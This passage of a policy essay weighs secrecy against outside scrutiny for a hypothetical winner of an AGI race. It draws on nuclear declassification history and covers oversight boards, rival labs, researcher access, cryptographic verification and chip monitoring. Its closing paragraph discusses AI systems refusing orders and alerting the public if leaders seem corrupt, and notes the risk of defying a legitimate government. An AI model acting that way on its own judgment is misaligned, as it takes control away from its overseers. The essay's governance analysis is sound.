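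Training methods are much harder to contain. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic because he thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he points out that trading firms keep equally simple secrets for years. But trading firms don't usually face the risk of a foreign government blackmailing their staff. Ord expects that key ideas would leak from even a project as secure as Los Alamos within about two months to two years.

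### One project or several

A government might try to improve security by merging its AI companies into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, argues that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help, but that China would have a stronger reason to attack it and might start sooner. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger, but considers a merger more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly skilled and has the strongest motive.

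Merging the companies would also remove competitors who know enough to recognize misconduct and would benefit from exposing it. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. A winner could do the same after its victory, and would then have more than one group of experts able to find faults in its systems.

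### Who can use each secret

A winner could keep the weights secret, since they mostly help thieves, and still publish the stated values and decision records, which mostly help critics. Kokotajlo proposes a similar compromise, in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticize the main decisions, scientists can study the systems and examine the safety case, and terrorists can't get the weights.

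Openness is hardest to defend for safety arguments. Even if Kokotajlo is right that publishing them would not speed up rivals, an enemy could search them for weaknesses. Suppose the winner argues that its AI will not wrongly cut power to a hospital because a second system checks every command and catches 98% of the bad ones in tests. The winner could publish the check and its success rate, which critics need, and show only cleared reviewers the 2% it missed, which would interest a saboteur.

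Sometimes even the outline would reveal too much. In 1942 physicists in the American bomb program calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. The whole world had a stake in whether they were right, but Ord notes that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review. He has some reason to regret this, because even a more careful calculation could be wrong. A 1954 hydrogen bomb test released three times as much energy as Los Alamos had predicted, though scientists had spent much longer on that prediction. But publishing the atmospheric calculation in 1942 would have shown Germany that leading American physicists took the bomb seriously. That reason for secrecy ended with Hiroshima.

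Giving critics access to the AI could also expose its secrets. Kokotajlo wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have closely monitored access to the winner's models, but Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets. Attackers can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, as OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek did with one of OpenAI's models. The imitation would normally give them less than a full copy would. The risk grows with the number of people who have access, but ten thousand researchers would add little to it if the winner sells its AI to millions of customers.

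### Five years, ten years or twenty

Within months of Hiroshima, American scientists were considering how long secrecy should last. On November 2, 1945, Groves appointed a Committee on Declassification under the physicist Richard Tolman, whose members included Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the declassification program, quoted its first report, dated November 17, in a 1950 article for *Physics Today*. The committee thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that such control would "weaken us disastrously for the future—perhaps twenty years hence".

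The committee was thinking mainly of scientific and military strength, not of government mistakes. Its members were also scientists, who had their own reasons to favor publication. Its prediction never had a proper test, because Groves accepted its recommendations and the government released a good deal of basic science. Still, the members had just built the bomb under strict secrecy, and they thought the harm from secrecy would grow with time.

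The committee sorted information into three classes. The government could release basic science immediately, and information with some bearing on production or weapons when international events allowed. The third class had to wait for a real reduction in the threat of atomic war. It included bomb designs and the size of the stockpile, which the committee put there so that the president and Congress could decide what to disclose. Five years later, according to Manley, it was still unclear how anyone was supposed to make that decision. The stockpile size, which critics needed most, was therefore subject to the same delay as the bomb designs a rival would most want, and there was no working procedure for releasing it.

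A winner could avoid this by setting a different limit for each kind of secret:

| Secret | When secrecy stops being worth much |
|---|---|
| Weights | When the model can no longer do serious harm in the wrong hands |
| Training methods | When rivals have discovered them, or are too far behind to benefit |
| Details of a weakness | When the winner has repaired it |
| Military instructions to the AI | When they no longer reveal current plans or methods |
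| Stated values and the outline of a safety argument | Usually from the start |

The winner can estimate how large a lead it needs before hiding its training methods from rivals matters much less. Suppose it needs to stay two years ahead, which Aschenbrenner considers a healthy lead, and a leak would save its rivals two years, the top of Ord's range for the atomic spies. The winner would then need a four-year lead to withstand a leak. With a three-year lead, a leak would leave it only one year ahead.

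This reasoning doesn't work for weights, because stealing them could erase almost any lead. A large lead helps only once the winner has turned it into things a thief can't copy, such as factories and missile defenses. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years could eventually let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. A rival that far behind might gain little from the weights, but a terrorist could still use them to make a biological weapon. The winner would therefore have good reason to guard the weights long after it stopped worrying about other states.

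A program with no serious rivals would have much less reason to hide its decisions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly going to win. It would promise to share the benefits of AI and not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. They would find that promise easier to believe if they could see what the United States had told its AI to do. Aschenbrenner also writes that he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". A secret program with no serious rivals would have lost much of the competition and probably some of the error correction.

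The winner's own officials would judge how large the lead is, and they could err in either direction. In November 1945 Groves thought the Soviets were probably twenty years from a bomb. By the four-year test he could have stopped worrying about leaks, and he would have been wrong. Officials who like secrecy could underestimate the lead for much longer, because there is always some country that might be catching up. Wellerstein, as quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, warns that once controls on information arrive, "they don't go away fast". The Atomic Energy Commission did not officially recognize until September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet Union tested its bomb, that some research related to atomic energy did not have to be secret from the start.

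## Ways to keep scrutiny inside a secret program

If officials can't be relied on to end secrecy at the right time, a legislature could require the program to give some outsiders access while it is still secret. Several writers have proposed ways to do this, mostly borrowed from nuclear regulation and export controls.

### Reviewers who answer to a legislature

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make AI development safer if the US government has merged it into a single project. She wants Congress to create a board of civilian technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid the training of each larger model and its use inside the project. Engineers would have to present a safety case before training, after the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and whenever the model got access to more systems.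 Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

She bases the AI board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to let them into the plants and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject those recommendations. The AI board's decisions would be binding, which would raise *q* in the survival model because the board could stop a training run without having to persuade anyone.

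With this power, the board would mostly catch mistakes about the AI systems themselves. For example, it could refuse to let an AI run the power grid until engineers showed how the AI decides who is a civilian. The board would have no say over whether officials may use the AI to search journalists' messages, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits its role to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to others. She admits that the line between the two is blurry, since fear of a rival can change how much risk a board accepts.

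For governance errors, her plan relies more on a special inspector general, an official who can demand records and hear complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the Pentagon must publish those reports within 60 days, except anything that would endanger national security. Employees could also take an objection to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command, speaking through a representative to stay anonymous. Any engineer could briefly halt a training run, though a saboteur could use the same power.

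The Drell panel is good evidence that cleared experts working for Congress can be frank. But it had no power to stop anything, and a winner could weaken even a stronger body without abolishing it. The president could leave seats empty, appoint friendly experts or decide that a reviewer has no need to know. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that a project's leaders have good reason to tell the president about it early. A president who is already involved will probably see a whistleblower as a traitor. The law that protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" may not help much, because AI risks are hard to specify in advance.

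### Two laboratories that check each other

The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore. Until 1992 they could test a design by exploding it. Once testing stopped, they had to rely much more on expert review, including reviews of each other's work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) called the reviews "healthy and robust" and concluded that having independent teams work on the same problem with different methods is valuable.

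An AI winner is in a similar position, because it can't test how its systems will behave in a future crisis. It could keep two laboratories that train models on different data, and have each examine the other's models before use. This might expose a blind spot that a reviewer built from the same data would share, without requiring any secret to leave the program. It would do little about governance or value choices, since both laboratories would take orders from the same leaders.

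The nuclear laboratories also show how such rivalry can fade. In a study of a possible replacement warhead, officials did not let the competing teams criticize each other's ideas before the final presentations. The National Academies found that this made the study less valuable, and the study also left deep resentment. The laboratories had not held a full design competition since 1992, and the National Academies committee expected that within about a decade they would have nobody left with hands-on experience of designing and exploding nuclear weapons. A winner could likewise keep its second laboratory open but give it no serious work.

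Rivalry also seems to help more with finding faults than with getting them repaired. The SRAM-A stayed on alert for sixteen years after the first warnings, even though the country had both laboratories the whole time.

### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy's comparison with export controls on encryption suggests a simple design. Officials published the key length that triggered a review but kept their own methods classified, and she wants them to likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model. They would also face a deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

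A winner could apply this to its own project. A public rule might say that no AI may control a power grid or read private messages until a review has approved it. Legislators could then ask whether the review took place, which would help expose governance errors. But they would not learn whether the secret test included any dockers.

Decades of export controls suggest that governments can publish a threshold without revealing the test. They are weaker evidence that a government would hold itself to a published threshold, because export rules apply to companies, which can lobby or sue when officials ignore the rules. The US framework for reviewing AI models, which the White House had still not published in September 2026, is a discouraging precedent.

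A threshold can measure the wrong thing even when it is applied honestly. Several laws and bills have based thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, because it is easy to measure beforehand. De Mooy points out that additional training that takes little computation can greatly change what a model can do without crossing the threshold. A winner could therefore obey such a rule while its systems became far more powerful.

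### Decisions that become public on a fixed date

The Manhattan Project's scientists designed its first system for releasing secrets. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* describes how a laboratory director and an expert called a Responsible Reviewer examined each document, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them.

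Scientific information was released generously, but business correspondence and other nontechnical documents, where many governance decisions would be recorded, were handled differently. The scientists' own committee had proposed that an army officer, not a Responsible Reviewer, rule on them. The army also refused at first to release anything that the guide did not expressly list as open. Later, the Atomic Energy Commission's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude that a release met the standard in the 1946 Act.

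With a fixed publication date, a record becomes public unless somebody acts to keep it closed. This would work best for decisions about governance and values, which are recorded in memos and instructions. The Federal Reserve transcripts suggest that officials prepare more carefully once they expect publication. But leaders who dislike the rule can claim exceptions, postpone the date or stop writing things down.

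De Mooy suggests penalizing the reviewing agency if it fails to publish its annual statistics and other reports. The agency would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if it kept failing to publish, its authority would expire until Congress renewed it. A winner's program could have the same rule, so that leaders who hid their decisions would lose the legal authority to make more.

### Kokotajlo's proposal

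Kokotajlo would open the program much further. He wants the heads of AI companies to promise not to build human-level AI in secret, and then make commitments that would make secrecy difficult:

1. Once its models reach a certain level on agreed tests, a company publishes its best internal score on every important measure of ability.
2. At least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally, so that they can look for faults and do safety research.
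3. The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees may criticize it publicly without asking permission.

Kokotajlo thinks this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models and the safety case. It could expose many errors about the AI systems, and some value choices if the safety case has to state what the systems are for. It would reveal less about governance, because test scores and access to a model don't show who has been giving it orders. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from a wider range of people.

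A company or a winner could keep the second promise in form only. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from July 2026, lists ways outsiders can get worse models than insiders. Developers may never release their best models, or may release them late, with restrictions or at a very high price. Delay would matter more as progress sped up. In one forecast the essay uses, the best internal models of February 2029 make software research 84 times faster, while models three months older make it only 9 times faster.

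People who study a model's faults need more than a fast model, and a commenter on the essay thinks they particularly need to be able to train it, look inside it and write the beginning of its replies. Other commenters disagreed about whether outside evaluators should say publicly what access they have. One thought that silence helped the companies, whose goodwill the evaluators currently depend on, while another thought that silence weakened the evaluators' own case. An evaluator who fears losing access might not complain when a winner reduces it.

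One objection is that these measures would leak too much. Kokotajlo replies that leaders tend to exaggerate the harm, since China will learn most of it by spying anyway. He used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. That seems too confident, because a rival could learn from a high score that something is possible, and a country that learned it was far behind might consider sabotage. But rivals couldn't work out from the score alone how to achieve it.

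Access is the riskiest part, and a winner could make it safer by admitting fewer people. In the survival model, going from two independent groups to twenty cut an error's chance of lasting five years from 78% to 14%. Fifty groups would cut it to about 5%, but it could not fall below 3% with any number of groups, because leaders in the model ignore half of the findings. So a few hundred researchers in independent groups would provide most of the benefit. The best argument for admitting ten thousand may be that a winner would find it hard to handpick that many friendly critics.

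The commenter who listed what researchers need also pointed out that companies have to protect their models from their own employees. Outsiders could use the same secure connections as employees, and would add little risk if there were, say, one outsider for every five employees with access.

### What the First Amendment would protect

A born-secret rule for AI would have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher stress that a secrecy label does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to ask the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified Defense Department research, and it lost. To win such a case over AI research, the government would need strong evidence of immediate harm, and in 2025 Mark and Scher thought there was none yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since found weaknesses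 in cryptography, which would make it easier to argue for blocking some research, but would hardly help the government block a finding about dockers.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. In the 1990s a court sided with an academic who wanted to publish his encryption program, partly because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher also think courts would more readily accept a license requirement for releasing models than a ban on publishing research. The licensing agency would have to set clear standards, decide promptly and justify each refusal, and developers could appeal to a court.

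This would let a winner keep its weights secret while leaving most outside critics free to speak, which is roughly what a good compromise requires. It would also protect some training methods that a rival would want.

The First Amendment is less useful for finding errors inside the program. It doesn't generally give the public access to government files, and people with clearances have signed nondisclosure agreements. The university researcher could publish her finding only because she had a public model to study. If the winner withdrew all such models, she would have much less to report, even though she would still have the right to speak.

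### A narrower secrecy rule and foreign inspectors

Aaron Scher also helped to write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from winning the race, not to govern a winner, but its article on restricted research offers a narrower alternative to the nuclear definition.

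One treaty proposal cites the born-secret rule as a precedent, but it would restrict only research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes much better training methods, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could publish, teach or fund prohibited research. Research showing that a model misunderstands the word "civilian" would probably remain legal. But the office could redraw the boundaries later, so a state that came to dominate it could restrict much more research.

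The next article would create reviewers whom neither government could dismiss. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The reports would go to the treaty's governing council, with as much as possible kept confidential. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing that lets the country that supplied information forbid others to pass it on, perhaps even to oversight bodies. A Chinese auditor could then know more about an American project than Congress does.

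Allied governments could also supply inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for an AI project led by the United States and shared with its allies and private companies. The United States would probably make the decisions, but its partners could see inside the project, raise objections and leave. Belfield argues that an American president would find it hard to secretly persuade several governments to join a surprise attack, and that such a large project would cause public debate in every country that paid for it.

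Allies could notice governance and value errors that Americans miss, because their interests differ. They would also have some power, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry. Belfield ranks an allied project ahead of a purely national or private one for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and no shared AI project exists to test them against.

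More partners also means more potential spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield would put the data centers in the United States, have American agencies run their security, and build on existing trust between allied intelligence services. That should reduce leaks, but it would also let the US government control much of what its partners see.

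### Verifying a fact without revealing the secret

Cryptography might let a winner prove something about its AI without revealing the AI itself. The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the file. If the winner published the fingerprint of its values document on the day training began, anyone could check whether a document it released later was the original.

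A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a winner could prove that the model with a given fingerprint answered 98 of 100 test questions correctly, without revealing the weights. Such proofs require far more computing than running the model, so they are hard to use on the largest systems.

A trusted AI inspector could answer broader questions. The winner and its critics would agree on an inspector, run it inside the winner's data center, let it read the logs and allow it to report only "yes" or "no". A thousand answers contain at most a thousand bits, whereas a large model's weights contain trillions, so nobody could steal the model this way. A single answer can still be dangerous if it reveals whether an attack is planned, so both sides would also have to agree on the questions. The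 critics would also need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the inspector or removed entries from the logs.

The methods closest to practical use check chips and reveal little about models. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't solve its puzzle in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Scher and colleagues add cameras, measurements of electricity use, and data cables too slow for training. They would still put inspectors on site at first, because owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring. In 2025 they thought secure monitoring built into chips was two to five years away.

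They also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify how people are using an existing one. A winner would already have its model, so anyone monitoring it would face the harder task.

A proof that a model passed a test is also only as good as the test. If the test left out the dockers, the winner could honestly prove a perfect score. Value choices are harder still to put in this form, because a proof needs a precise statement that is either true or false. The winner could prove that it trained its AI on a particular document, but not that the document describes the right values. People would have to read the document to judge that, and fortunately it is one of the safest things to publish.

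### What could be made binding before victory

All these designs work only if the winner still respects them once it has no serious rivals. Legislatures can repeal laws, presidents can remove inspectors, and a winner can send its allies home. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold all the power even if everyone else is watching.

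The best time to bind the winner is therefore before it wins, while it still needs other people's money, chips and cooperation. A promise about future behavior is worth little at that point. It is better for outsiders to obtain something that the winner can't easily take back:

| What outsiders could hold before victory | When it would stop helping |
|---|---|
| Copies of published scores, safety cases and fingerprints | They remain valid, but show only what had happened by then |
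| Keys to sealed records of decisions | When the winner stops adding records |
| Factories that make essential chips or equipment | When the winner can make its own |
| A share in the power to switch off the project's chips | When the winner replaces or alters the chips |
| Seats on a board with legal powers | When leaders no longer fear courts or voters |

Sealed records would be a stronger form of dated disclosure. Each month, the project would encrypt its log of decisions and give copies to several institutions, such as a court, an opposition party and two allied parliaments. It would split the key among them so that any three could open the log after a year, whether or not the winner agreed. The winner could stop depositing logs or leave things out of them, but a missing deposit would be obvious immediately. Spies would have to compromise three institutions to read a log early, which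 is a real risk for recent military orders but a small one for most other decisions.

Control over chips is a stronger check because it could stop the AI as well as expose a mistake. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for devices that would let its governing council disable chips remotely if the council could not verify how they were being used. But an enemy might find a way to use these devices, and a country at war would be very reluctant to install them.

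The most durable option might be to build the safeguards into the AI itself. Kokotajlo asks whether AI systems should refuse orders and alert the public if their leaders become corrupt. Before the war is won, a legislature could require the systems to report certain orders to an inspector and refuse to help anyone remove that inspector. This would last only if the winner's leaders couldn't retrain the systems on their own, so outsiders would need a say in any retraining. But a rule that leaders can't remove is a form of lock-in. If the rule defined corruption badly, the AI might defy a legitimate government, and correcting the mistake would require the consent of everyone with a say in retraining.
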